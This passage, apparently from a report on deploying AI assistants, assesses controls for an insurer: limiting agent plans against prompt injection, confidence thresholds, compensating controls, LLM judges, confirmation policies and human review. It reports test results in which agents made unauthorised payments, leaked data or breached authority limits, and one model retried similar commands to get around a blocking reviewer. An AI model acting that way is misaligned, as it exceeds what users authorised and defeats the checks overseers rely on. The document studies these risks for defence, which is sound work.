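Checks on data cause a different loss. To pay an invoice, an agent often needs the account number printed on it, which an attacker may have written. SPA rejects plans that let untrusted data control a sensitive action, and Girrens and Wang attribute most of its lost tasks to such rejections. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports the same pattern in another system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 messaging tasks without its data policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 of the 21 under the same conditions.

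Less strict defences can preserve more work but let some attacks through. On AgentDojo, a filter that chose the tools for each task in advance reduced the task completion rate from 63.5% to 61.5% and the attack success rate from 30.7% to 8.3%. On AgentDyn, a filter of this type blocked tools that the agent turned out to need, and GPT-4o completed only 8.3% of the tasks.

These measurements come from older models, and newer ones may write better plans. But no model can plan for a step that depends on text it hasn't yet received, so how much a deployer loses by planning in advance depends on how predictable its work is. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little, because the right sequence of actions rarely depends on what a stranger writes. The insurer's replies to customers also mostly follow a fixed sequence. An assistant that investigates disputed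 claims would probably lose much more, because it would need to follow up whatever it found.

### Answering only when confident

Restricting the assistant's powers doesn't stop it from putting a wrong deductible in a letter. For such errors, the insurer can let the assistant answer only some cases, which is called selective answering. The system gives each draft a confidence score, sends the drafts that score above a threshold and passes the rest to a clerk. The insurer needs to know the share of cases the assistant answers, called coverage, and the error rate among those cases, because those letters reach customers without going through a clerk.

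The score might come from the probabilities the model gave to its words, if the vendor supplies them. The insurer could also have the assistant draft a letter several times and measure how often the drafts agree on the facts. The table uses invented results for the insurer's 10,000 monthly letters, 200 of which contain a material error.

| Confidence threshold | Letters answered (coverage) | Errors among them | Error rate among answered letters | Correct drafts withheld |
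|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 (100%) | 200 | 2.0% | 0 |
| 0.80 | 9,000 (90%) | 110 | 1.2% | 910 |
| 0.90 | 7,500 (75%) | 60 | 0.8% | 2,360 |
| 0.97 | 5,000 (50%) | 30 | 0.6% | 4,830 |

Each further reduction in errors costs more. A threshold of 0.80 withholds 1,000 letters and stops 90 errors, or one for every 11 letters. Raising it to 0.90 withholds another 1,500 letters and stops 50 more errors, or one for every 30 letters. Raising it again to 0.97 stops one more error for every 83 letters withheld. If a clerk's letter costs $5 and a wrong letter costs $200 on average, withholding letters pays for itself as long as it stops at least one error for every 40 letters. The insurer should therefore choose 0.90, assuming that its clerks write the withheld letters correctly.

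The method works only if wrong drafts tend to get lower scores than correct ones. If the scores were unrelated to accuracy, answering half the letters would leave 100 errors and the same 2% error rate. The insurer has to test the scores on letters whose correct contents it knows, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

No practical threshold will catch confident errors such as the 30 wrong letters in the table that score above 0.97. If the policy software gives the assistant an outdated file, all the drafts will quote the same wrong deductible, and their agreement will make the error look reliable. An attacker's hidden instruction could also produce the same false statement in every draft. Comparing the draft with the current policy record could still catch the wrong deductible.

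The opposite failure is to turn away legitimate questions. At a threshold of 0.90, 94% of the withheld drafts were correct. For letters, this means extra work for clerks, but a customer using a chatbot may get no answer unless the system passes the question to a person. The refusals may mainly affect customers with unusual policies or unfamiliar ways of writing, so the insurer should measure the share of questions the system answers separately for these groups.

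Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that filters that reject questions outside a permitted topic may also refuse some valid requests, and that an attacker can get a forbidden question through by combining it with a permitted one. The insurer has to review a sample of refusals as well as answers to find out how many legitimate questions its system turns away, because many customers who get no answer will leave without complaining.

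## How much can automated checks around the model catch?

Some wrong letters still get through when the insurer restricts the assistant's tasks and withholds its less confident drafts. In the insurer example, 60 a month remained at a confidence threshold of 0.90. The insurer can add automatic checks between the assistant and the customer to stop more of them. Each check is a compensating control, and the payment-card industry has had rules for judging such controls for about twenty years.

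### Tests from the payment-card industry

Businesses that handle card payments follow a security standard, PCI DSS, that requires them to make stored card numbers unreadable, usually by encrypting them. Version 1.1 of the *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard*, from September 2006, allowed a company that could not do this to use compensating controls instead. The company could separate the database from the rest of its network, restrict who could reach it and block common attacks on it.

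Those controls left gaps that encryption would have closed, because someone who has the disk does not need to get through the network. A reader called Adam, commenting on the security blog post *New PCI DSS is out* (Shostack + Friends, 2006), pointed out that the controls missed stolen equipment, lost backups and computers resold without proper wiping.

The current version, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), allows a compensating control only where a legitimate and documented technical or business constraint prevents a company from meeting a requirement as written. O’Connor and Bloomfield say in *All About INFI*, a presentation for the Council, that business convenience and poor planning do not count as constraints. The insurer's inability to change the vendor's model would probably qualify, but its reluctance to repair its own policy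 software would not.

The control must then pass several tests, which the table applies to the filter in the insurer's register. This filter compares the deductible in each draft with the customer's file. The original requirement would be that every letter states the correct deductible.

| Test in PCI DSS | What it means for the deductible filter |
|---|---|
| Meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement | The filter must check every letter, including those that write the amount in words |
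| Provide a similar level of defence | Letters that pass should be about as accurate as if the model did not have the defect |
| Go "above and beyond" existing requirements | The vendor's own filters don't count, because they were already running when the insurer measured how often the defect occurs |
| Address the additional risk of not meeting the requirement | The insurer needs a way to help customers who rely on a wrong letter that gets through |
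| Work now and in the future, without excusing past failures | A filter installed in November does not correct October's letters, so the insurer must recheck those |

A company can easily fail the "above and beyond" test by counting something it already does. The standard gives the example of a company that does not encrypt administrators' passwords as they cross its network. The company can't compensate by requiring complex passwords and locking accounts after failed logins, because the standard already requires both and neither stops an eavesdropper from reading the passwords.

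Like a deployer waiting for its vendor, the company in another example can't repair a vulnerable system because the vendor has not released a security update. No single measure is sufficient, but the company could compensate by isolating the system within its network, letting only the necessary devices connect, and monitoring all traffic to it.

An assessor must re-examine each compensating control every year, and the company must keep it working in between. The Council's June 2026 announcement, *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, adds that nobody who helped design or install a control may assess it. These rules don't apply to letters without card data, but the insurer should copy the one on independent assessment, because an engineer who wrote a filter for amounts such as "$500" is likely to test it on amounts written that way. Where an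 AI system handles card data, the Council's *AI Principles Securing the Use of AI in Payment Environments* says that the system's complexity doesn't excuse missing a requirement.

### Comparing a draft with records and sources

In the simplest check, software extracts the amounts, dates and policy numbers from a draft letter and compares them with the customer's record in a database. It returns a match, a mismatch or a report that it found nothing to compare. It can also apply rules that need little or no customer data, such as holding any letter whose deadline has already passed.

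If the software finds nothing to compare, it should send the letter to a clerk. Then, if a change in the model's wording disables the check, the insurer will notice the extra work and can repair the check.

A number that matches the customer's record can still be wrong. The record may be out of date, or the letter may give the $500 deductible for theft when the claim is for flood damage. The check also can't verify statements that don't correspond to a field, such as an explanation of why the insurer refused a claim.

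For those statements, the insurer could require the assistant to cite a clause of the policy and quote it exactly. Software can then confirm that the clause exists and contains the quoted words. This catches invented clauses and altered quotations, but it doesn't show that the clause supports the decision. For example, a letter might accurately quote an exclusion for flood damage even though a later amendment restored the customer's flood cover. Someone or something has to read both passages to judge whether the exclusion still applies.

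### A second model as judge

A company can have a second language model, known as an LLM judge, review the draft alongside the source material. The judge returns a verdict or a score, sometimes with a list of problems. It can assess free text that ordinary software can't, and it costs far less than a person.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) tested such judges on medical notes that AI products called scribes write from conversations between doctors and patients. In three earlier audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in scribes' notes.

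To measure whether a judge could find omissions, the researchers needed notes in which they knew exactly what was missing. They could not use clinicians' notes as written, because all 98 they checked, from two public collections, differed materially from the transcript of the consultation. So they listed the facts in each transcript, corrected the note against the list, and then introduced a single error. Their main test used 293 notes with a fact removed, 202 with something added or altered, and 112 intact notes.

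They built eight judges by combining three choices, each with two options. Each judge checked either only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether the note was complete. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. It answered either once or eight times, with the eight answers combined.

In one test, eight judges rated notes containing an error and the same notes without it. Counting ties as half, they rated the intact note higher 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. A coin toss would give 50%.

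A judge in deployment has no intact version of the note to compare against, so the study also measured how often each judge flagged a note on its own. The best of the judges that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of intact notes, a difference that could be due to chance. The two yes-or-no judges that checked completeness flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of intact ones.

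If a note records an allergy that the patient never mentioned, a judge can search the transcript for it and find that it isn't there. A judge is less likely to notice when the note leaves out a real allergy, because every remaining sentence is still true and nothing in the note prompts the judge to look for the allergy.

The researchers tried five kinds of remedy. Each range in the table covers the four pairs of judges that differed only in the choice named in that row. The last two rows each compare a single pair.

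| Remedy | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Check completeness too | 1.0–9.6% → 4.7–42.3% | 1.5–8.9% → 5.7–32.1% |
| Give a score instead of yes or no | 9.6–42.3% → 1.0–8.3% | 7.4–32.1% → 1.5–6.5% |
| Ask eight times instead of once | 1.0–40.3% → 2.4–42.3% | 1.5–31.8% → 2.1–32.1% |
| Tell the judge explicitly to report omissions | 13.1% → 25.6% | 12.1% → 12.1% |
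| Let software search for a better prompt | 13.0% → 8.4% | 6.4% → 6.4% |

Fox and colleagues called detection usable if a judge flagged faulty notes more often than chance would explain while flagging at most 10% of intact ones. None of the remedies met this standard. The first two mostly raised or lowered the judges' suspicion of every note. The explicit instruction came closest, but the judge still flagged too many intact notes.

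These results depend partly on the computing budget. The judges had to answer briefly and without reasoning first, a limit meant to reflect costs in practice. When one judge was allowed to reason at length, it preferred the intact note to one with an omission 67% of the time, up from 57%. A judge using a Gemini model also did better, flagging about 20% of notes with an omission and at most 3.6% of intact ones. Both judges were still much better at finding additions than omissions.

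Changing the task helped more. In one method, a model listed the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and a second step graded how serious each omission would be. The system then checked the note for each fact and flagged the note if any critical fact was missing. It flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of intact notes. When a single prompt told a model to list the facts and then check them, and the model had plenty of room to reason, it flagged 36.9% and 6.2% respectively, at about a tenth of the cost.

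The first method worked only because it acted on individual facts. Averaging the same results into one score per note worked less well, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changed the average. On a smaller set of notes, with both methods at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission and the average caught 7.6%.

Even the better method missed nearly two-thirds of the faulty notes. It did worst when the missing fact still appeared under another heading, catching four of 57 such cases, while the rule about critical facts caught none.

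The insurer could use the same approach for letters that refuse a claim. A general judge might approve a letter that omits the appeal deadline, because everything it does say is correct. A list of required items would include the deadline, the clause and the address for complaints. The insurer has an advantage over a clinic, since many of these facts are already in its database and ordinary software can check for them.

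The insurer should also estimate the false alarms before it installs a judge. If the single prompt's rates held for its 10,000 letters, the judge would catch 74 of the 200 bad ones and flag about 608 good ones, so a clerk would read roughly eight correct letters for each wrong one. But the rates may not hold. When Fox and colleagues tried the prompt on notes from commercial scribes, only 55.8% of the notes in which a panel had found no fault received the perfect score needed to pass, and they had to set a new threshold.

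### Asking before acting

An agent that pays claims or shares files needs a check before it acts. Under a confirmation policy, the agent describes what it is about to do and a person approves or refuses. If the policy is part of the agent's instructions, the agent has to recognise when to ask.

OpenAI tested a policy of this kind in workplace software for email, messaging, project management and sales. It deliberately made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. The table gives the rates of "misaligned outcomes", such as payments or disclosures that the user had not authorised. The rate for each type of outcome presumably covers only the tasks that tested for it, since some of these rates exceed the overall rate.

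| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

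The policy removed 57% of Sol's misaligned outcomes but only 12% of Astra's. Astra had fewer to begin with, so the absolute reduction was bound to be smaller. But if the policy had removed the same share as it did for Sol, Astra's rate would have fallen to about 1.5%. Astra's errors must have been harder for the policy to prevent than Sol's, unless the difference is partly chance, which is hard to judge because OpenAI's figures have no margins of error.

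OpenAI had trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so Astra probably avoided the obvious mistakes even without the policy. The remaining mistakes would be ones where it did not recognise the danger. If Astra does not recognise that a shared document contains a client's private data, an instruction to ask before disclosing such data will not make it ask. The rate of data exfiltration did not fall, which fits this explanation.

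A deployer that measured a 57% reduction on Sol and assumed the same for Astra would have expected half of Astra's actual rate of misaligned outcomes. The gap between the models also depends on the controls. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Sol's rate in these tasks was only two to three times Astra's. That is true with the policy in place, but without it Sol's rate was 5.5 times Astra's.

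The insurer can make confirmation more dependable by enforcing it in ordinary software, like the tool limits described earlier. Its payment program could hold any payout above $1,000 until a clerk approves it, whatever the assistant outputs. The program should show the clerk the payee and amount it will use, because the assistant's summary could be wrong or influenced by an attacker. Smaller payouts would still go through without approval, as would any harmful action that nobody had listed as requiring it.

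Each approval should also cover only one action. OpenAI tested its "dots" (always-on agents that run on Astra) on sequences of related tasks in which the limits of their authority changed. The share of runs containing a moderate breach of those limits was 8.6% with five tasks between the first and the last, and 19.7% with ten.

A second model can take over some approvals. Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, checks certain commands and blocks those it judges unsafe. OpenAI tested it on 30 difficult cases in each of six categories and found it slightly weaker where it was unclear whether the user had authorised an action. An agent may also try to get around Auto-review after a denial. Sol did so in 5% of test runs, usually by repeating a similar command, while Astra never did.

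Some mistakes do less harm if someone can undo them. The insurer could hold every change of bank account for 48 hours and notify the customer at the old phone number, giving the customer time to object to a fraudulent change. Deleted files could stay in a recovery folder for a month. Errors that nobody notices in time still take effect, and some actions cannot be undone. The insurer could hold or reverse many unauthorised transactions like those Astra still made in OpenAI's tests, but it could not recall leaked data. It has to guard against leaks by limiting what the assistant can read and send.

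### How errors get past several checks

A check's miss rate is one minus its catch rate. If a fraction *d* of letters contain an error, and two checks in turn miss fractions *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the errors that reach them, the residual rate is

*r* = *d* × *m*₁ × *m*₂,

with another factor for each further check. A check that catches 60% of the insurer's 200 monthly errors leaves 200 × 0.4 = 80 wrong letters, a residual rate of 0.8%. A second check that catches 60% of those 80 would leave 32, and a third would leave 13.

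In practice, the second check may catch far fewer of the 80, because the first removes mainly the errors that are easy to find. Let *q* be the chance that a check misses a particular error. One check misses the average of *q* over all errors. Two similar checks both miss an error with probability *q*², so together they miss the average of *q*², which is

(average of *q*)² + (variance of *q*).

The variance is zero only if every error is equally hard to find. Otherwise, more errors get past both checks than you would expect from multiplying the two miss rates.

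Suppose that 120 of the 200 errors are easy to catch, each with a 10% chance of getting past a check, and 80 are hard to catch, each with an 85% chance. A single check still misses 40% of the errors on average.

| Number of checks | Wrong letters left if all errors are equally hard | Wrong letters left with 120 easy and 80 hard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 32 | 59 |
| 3 | 13 | 49 |

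After two checks, almost all the remaining errors are hard ones, and a third check of the same kind removes only about ten more. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that each check has an independent chance of catching a hard error. In the study of medical notes, a judge gave the same verdict on the same note 93.2% of the time, which is why asking it eight times added so little.

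Using another vendor's model as the judge may not help much either. The Gemini judges in the study were also far better at finding additions than omissions. Different vendors' models are trained on similar text and work in similar ways, so they can share a weakness. A judge may also read the same outdated policy file as the assistant, or the same customer email with a hidden instruction, and make the same mistake.

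The two methods that listed facts before checking them also tended to miss the same consultations. Fox and colleagues report that, out of 112 consultations, both methods flagged 52, only the single prompt flagged 25, only the rule about critical facts flagged 7, and neither flagged 28. The single prompt therefore missed 35 consultations and the rule missed 53. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 35 × 53 / 112 = 17. Both missed 28, two-thirds more. Part of the excess may arise because some consultations had more faulty notes than others, which gave both methods more chances to flag them.

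Checks that work differently are more likely to catch each other's misses. A database comparison can find a plausible but wrong deductible that every model misses, and a list of required items can reveal a missing deadline that the comparison would miss. Each additional check also stops some correct letters. If two judges wrongly flagged 2.7% and 6.2% of the insurer's 9,800 good letters, clerks could have up to 872 extra letters to read each month.

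The insurer can avoid guessing about the overlap by testing all its checks together. It could put 200 drafts with known errors through the whole sequence and count how many pass every check. If 59 do, the combined miss rate is about 30%, even if separate tests of two checks had suggested 16%. This test only uses errors that the insurer has already found, so it also needs someone to read a random sample of the letters that passed every check.

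## How many of the remaining errors do human reviewers catch?

Suppose the insurer's automatic checks leave 80 wrong letters a month, and clerks read every letter before it goes out. If the clerks catch 40% of these errors, 48 wrong letters reach customers, and if they catch 20%, 64 do. Many organisations depend on this step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which rely primarily on human evaluation. Researchers have rarely measured what share of errors such reviewers catch, but most of the available figures are below half.

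### Doctors who approved faulty drafts

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the closest parallel to the insurer's clerks, a 2025 experiment by Joshua Biro and colleagues. Twenty practising primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients. Four drafts contained significant errors: one misspelt a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic emergency for a stomach bug.

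At most 7 of the 20 doctors (35%) caught any given error. Five (25%) caught the error involving the diabetic emergency, and only one doctor corrected all four drafts.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and left the error in. The insurer therefore can't use the share of letters its clerks edit to measure how many errors they catch.

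The doctors had little sense of how much they had missed. Afterwards, 75% said the drafts were safe to use and 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, although 19 of the 20 had just sent at least one reply containing an error. The rates are uncertain because the study included only 20 doctors and four errors. They also don't show how often the same doctors would have missed these dangers when writing replies themselves.

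### Experts who noticed more errors

Reviewers did somewhat better in a study by Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) of *EduPanel*, an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the reviewers that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors.

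The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors that the researchers judged valid. An error counted as caught if an expert marked their agreement as 1 or 2 out of 5. The experts also objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. The catch rate rose with the size of the error, from 29% for scores two points off to 55% for scores four points off.

Even so, the experts revised only 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct score. In this study, leaving a rating alone was often the right response to a bad AI score, because the expert had made an independent judgment first. By contrast, a clerk who doubts a draft letter but leaves it unchanged sends the error to the customer.

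False alarms would matter more at the insurer, where errors are much rarer. If its clerks matched the experts' rates, they would catch 35 of the 80 wrong letters and question about 990 of the 9,920 correct ones. Each false alarm would take time to investigate, and a clerk might introduce an error by changing a correct letter.

### Lawyers and programmers

Some errors get through even when a simple search would reveal them. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings, some by people without lawyers, that cited fabricated material. The number was growing each year despite court sanctions. Nobody knows how many fabricated citations other filers removed before filing, so these cases can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

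Invented cases are among the easier legal errors to find. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had more trouble with misleading summaries of real cases. One described AI answers that cited a real decision for a principle that was not in it.

In programming, most of the evidence is about whether anyone reviews the code at all. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 code changes that AI agents had proposed to open-source projects. About 61% received no recorded review, and people took part in reviewing only 16%.

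Many projects review little of their code, whether people or AI wrote it. In projects that had both kinds of change, people took part in reviewing 30% of the AI-written changes and 31% of the human-written ones. Their comments differed more. About 26% of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. The remaining comments included brief approvals such as "lgtm" (looks good to me), so a recorded human review does not always mean that someone examined the code.

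*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while human review comments per line declined. The paper interprets this as a sign that reviewers can't keep up, though cleaner code could also explain the decline.

### Why people miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

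| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

Not all professionals defer to machines in this way. *Man and machine* (2026) reviewed studies of judges who received computer-generated risk scores and found no evidence of over-reliance. In a field trial with a sample of 1,891, the scores had no detectable effect. However, a judge can ignore a score and decide the case as usual, while a clerk has to find a reason to change a finished letter.

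Rare errors are also harder to catch. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research which finds that people watching for signals detect a smaller share of them as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. In the experiments above, 22% of the doctors' drafts and 30% of the radiologists' last 40 suggestions were wrong. In the insurer's case, only one letter in 125 is wrong by the time it reaches a clerk. At three minutes a letter, a clerk would come across an error about once every six hours. The insurer should therefore not assume that its clerks will do as well as the people in these experiments.

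Biro and colleagues suggested that the doctors in their study became less vigilant because most drafts were sound. If so, a more accurate assistant could lower the share of remaining errors that reviewers catch. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises a similar, older argument by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that automating routine work leaves people to watch for the unexpected while they lose the skill to deal with it.

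People also check less when they are in a hurry or think little is at stake. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents described skimming summaries, approving commands without examining them and turning to other things while the agent worked. Some did so deliberately because they thought the task did not deserve more effort. That can be sensible for one unimportant task, but a clerk who decides letter by letter how carefully to check may underestimate the combined harm from errors in thousands of letters.

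### When checking costs as much as writing

Some checks require nearly all the work that the draft was meant to save. A clerk can catch a wrong deductible in a letter by comparing one number with the file, but may have to read the whole policy to notice that the letter omits a relevant exclusion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

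The Dartmouth study *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-drafted replies to patients by comparing them with clinicians' replies, using sets of 100 to 300 messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* warns that doctors may spend longer editing drafts than they would spend writing replies, but the study did not measure how long editing took. Dartmouth also reports an analysis of 146,000 conversations. People have read more into that number than it supports, because 144,000 of those conversations were training data.

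The best drafts would reduce a clinician's edits by an estimated 25% to 26%. Using another clinician's reply as the draft would reduce them by only 24%, so differences between clinicians, rather than AI errors, account for much of the editing. Tim Burdick, a doctor and co-author of the study, guessed that editing would have to fall below 30% of a message before drafts brought a substantial benefit. He said colleagues reported saving about a quarter of their time on shorter messages.

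Checking the drafts for omissions would be especially laborious because the reviewer has to think through the patient's problem afresh. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while small models without special adaptation did so in 2%. In one case, a draft suggested that a woman with constant nausea might need to change her diet, while the doctor asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer who checks only the draft's sentences will miss that question, just as the AI judges missed omissions in medical notes.

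For the insurer, reading 10,000 letters at three minutes each takes 500 hours a month, the work of about three full-time clerks. At $30 an hour, this costs $15,000. If the clerks catch 32 of the 80 errors, the insurer pays about $470 per error caught, and if they catch 16, about $940. In the earlier example, a wrong letter cost $200 on average, so reading every letter would cost more money than it would save.

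Reading only the riskiest letters could be worth the cost. In an earlier example, 24 of 300 letters refusing a claim contained errors. If automatic checks removed 60% of these, about ten would remain. Clerks could read all 300 letters for $450 and catch 40% of the remaining errors, or about four, at a cost of about $117 each. A wrong refusal probably costs more than $200, which strengthens the case for reading these letters.

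### Reviewers with a false idea of the error rate

How carefully someone should check depends on how often the drafts are wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes this with a model from search theory. Let *q* be the share of drafts with an error and κ the average number of minutes needed to find one. After *V* minutes of checking, the share of drafts with an undiscovered error is *q* × exp(−*V*/κ). An error found now takes *R* minutes to repair, while a missed error takes up *c* minutes later.

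Another minute of checking is worthwhile only if it saves more than a minute on average. It finds an error with a probability of about *q* × exp(−*V*/κ)/κ, and each error found saves *c* − *R* minutes. A sensible reviewer therefore stops when the share of drafts with an undiscovered error falls to

κ/(*c* − *R*).

With Lijo's example values of κ = 5, *c* = 600 and *R* = 10, this limit is 0.85%. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft, and if 2% are wrong, about four minutes. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A better AI saves checking time in this model, but the finished work becomes more accurate only once the AI's error rate falls below 0.85%.

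The calculation assumes the reviewer knows the true error rate. A reviewer who thinks the rate is ten times lower will stop checking too soon and, if they check at all, let ten times as many errors through. The work will look faster because the effects of those errors appear later.

Lijo tested this prediction on AI models rather than people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs written by another model, each containing nine figures. It could look up the correct figures one at a time, and its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours. Thirty percent of the briefs contained errors. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. Those were nine of the 12 faulty briefs, so the reviewer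 caught only 25% of them.

The reviewing model corrected every wrong figure it looked up, so every error it missed was in a figure it hadn't looked up. Telling it to treat claims about the other model's record as unverified barely helped, and 17.5% of the briefs still went out with errors. People may respond differently, but the result is directly relevant to companies that use one model to review another. If the reviewer's instructions misstate the other model's error rate, the reviewer could stop looking figures up.

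There is some evidence that people also work faster and less accurately with AI. Lijo cites a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues that gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 would handle it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% answered correctly. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of how to use it took 26.2 minutes on average, and 60.0% answered correctly. Misplaced trust could explain this, but so could low stakes, since participants in an experiment lose little by checking less.

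### How many clean letters justify skipping review

An organisation can reasonably stop reviewing drafts if they are accurate enough. Lijo calculates how many consecutive error-free drafts would show this at 95% confidence, using the same reasoning as the rule of three. If the threshold below which checking stops being worthwhile is an error rate of 0.85%, it takes 352 drafts. In the experiment with financial briefs, checking all nine figures took 27 minutes and an error lost 600 minutes, so the threshold was 4.5% and 67 drafts would be enough.

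For the insurer, a review costs $1.50 and prevents a $200 loss in 40% of the cases where the letter is wrong. Review pays for itself if the error rate is above 1.50/(0.4 × 200), or about 1.9%, so the insurer would need to see about 160 letters in a row without an error to justify skipping it. But even at the true error rate of 0.8%, the insurer would see such a run only 28% of the time. A larger sample that allows for an occasional error would be more practical.

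These audits are reliable only if the auditor finds nearly every error. If ordinary clerks who catch 40% of errors read 160 letters and report no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 4.7%. The auditor needs more time than a clerk normally has and should check each letter against the complete file.

The insurer should audit each type of letter separately. Under the formula, a low catch rate makes skipping review easier to justify. At a catch rate of 20%, review is worth its cost only above an error rate of 3.75%. But the errors still reach customers, so the insurer should put the money it saves by skipping review towards a better check.

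### Amazon's disputed approval rule

In early March 2026, outages on Amazon's retail website prevented some customers from checking out or seeing prices. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the Financial Times reported that an internal briefing had linked a series of incidents to AI-assisted changes, and that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for all such changes.

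Amazon denied introducing this rule. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed the outage to its systems, which had let the engineer's mistake affect more than it should have.

Other reporting suggests that Amazon did tighten its reviews. In *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Roytburg (2026) relays the Financial Times's account of two versions of the briefing, the earlier of which named AI-assisted changes as a factor. CNBC reported that a senior vice president planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes three months of extra approvals and documentation for critical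 systems, which apparently applied whether or not an engineer had used AI.

These accounts are partly compatible, because Amazon could have tightened approval for critical systems without a special rule for AI. It has confirmed that it took a similar step after an earlier incident in its cloud business, when it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The public evidence is not enough to tell whether managers announced the senior sign-off rule that the Financial Times described.

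No one has published figures on how many faulty changes the extra reviews caught. In the one incident that involved AI, a senior engineer might have questioned the advice, but might also have relied on the same outdated wiki. Correcting the wiki and limiting how far one mistake could spread would have helped either way.

### Review designs that help

Making people accountable for their decisions has some of the more direct evidence among ways to improve review. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable checked more and showed less automation bias. To build on this, Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which developers must explain selected work to an independent auditor without AI assistance. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. Nobody has yet shown that these audits help reviewers catch more errors.

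Another approach is to make reviewers form their own judgment before they see the AI's. A 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, cited by Dong and colleagues, found that "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people think before accepting an answer, can reduce over-reliance. In Dong and colleagues' own study, experts rated each video before they saw the AI's score. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points when they saw genuine AI scores, although some of that gain may have come from rating the videos a second time.

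The insurer could use this approach for its riskiest letters. Before opening a draft that refuses a claim, the clerk would read the file and record the decision, the relevant clause and the appeal deadline. Software would then compare these with the draft. This takes longer than reading the draft, but the clerk is more likely to notice something the draft left out.

Reviewers may also check more carefully after seeing the system fail. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 Indian law students in which those who had come across several fabricated citations scored 4.2 out of 5 for verification, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none. Students who check more will also find more fabrications, so the survey can't show whether finding them led students to check more. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's early experience of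 a system strongly shapes how they use it later. The insurer could therefore include known errors in a clerk's first training batch, whereas the first ten suggestions in the mammogram experiment were all correct.

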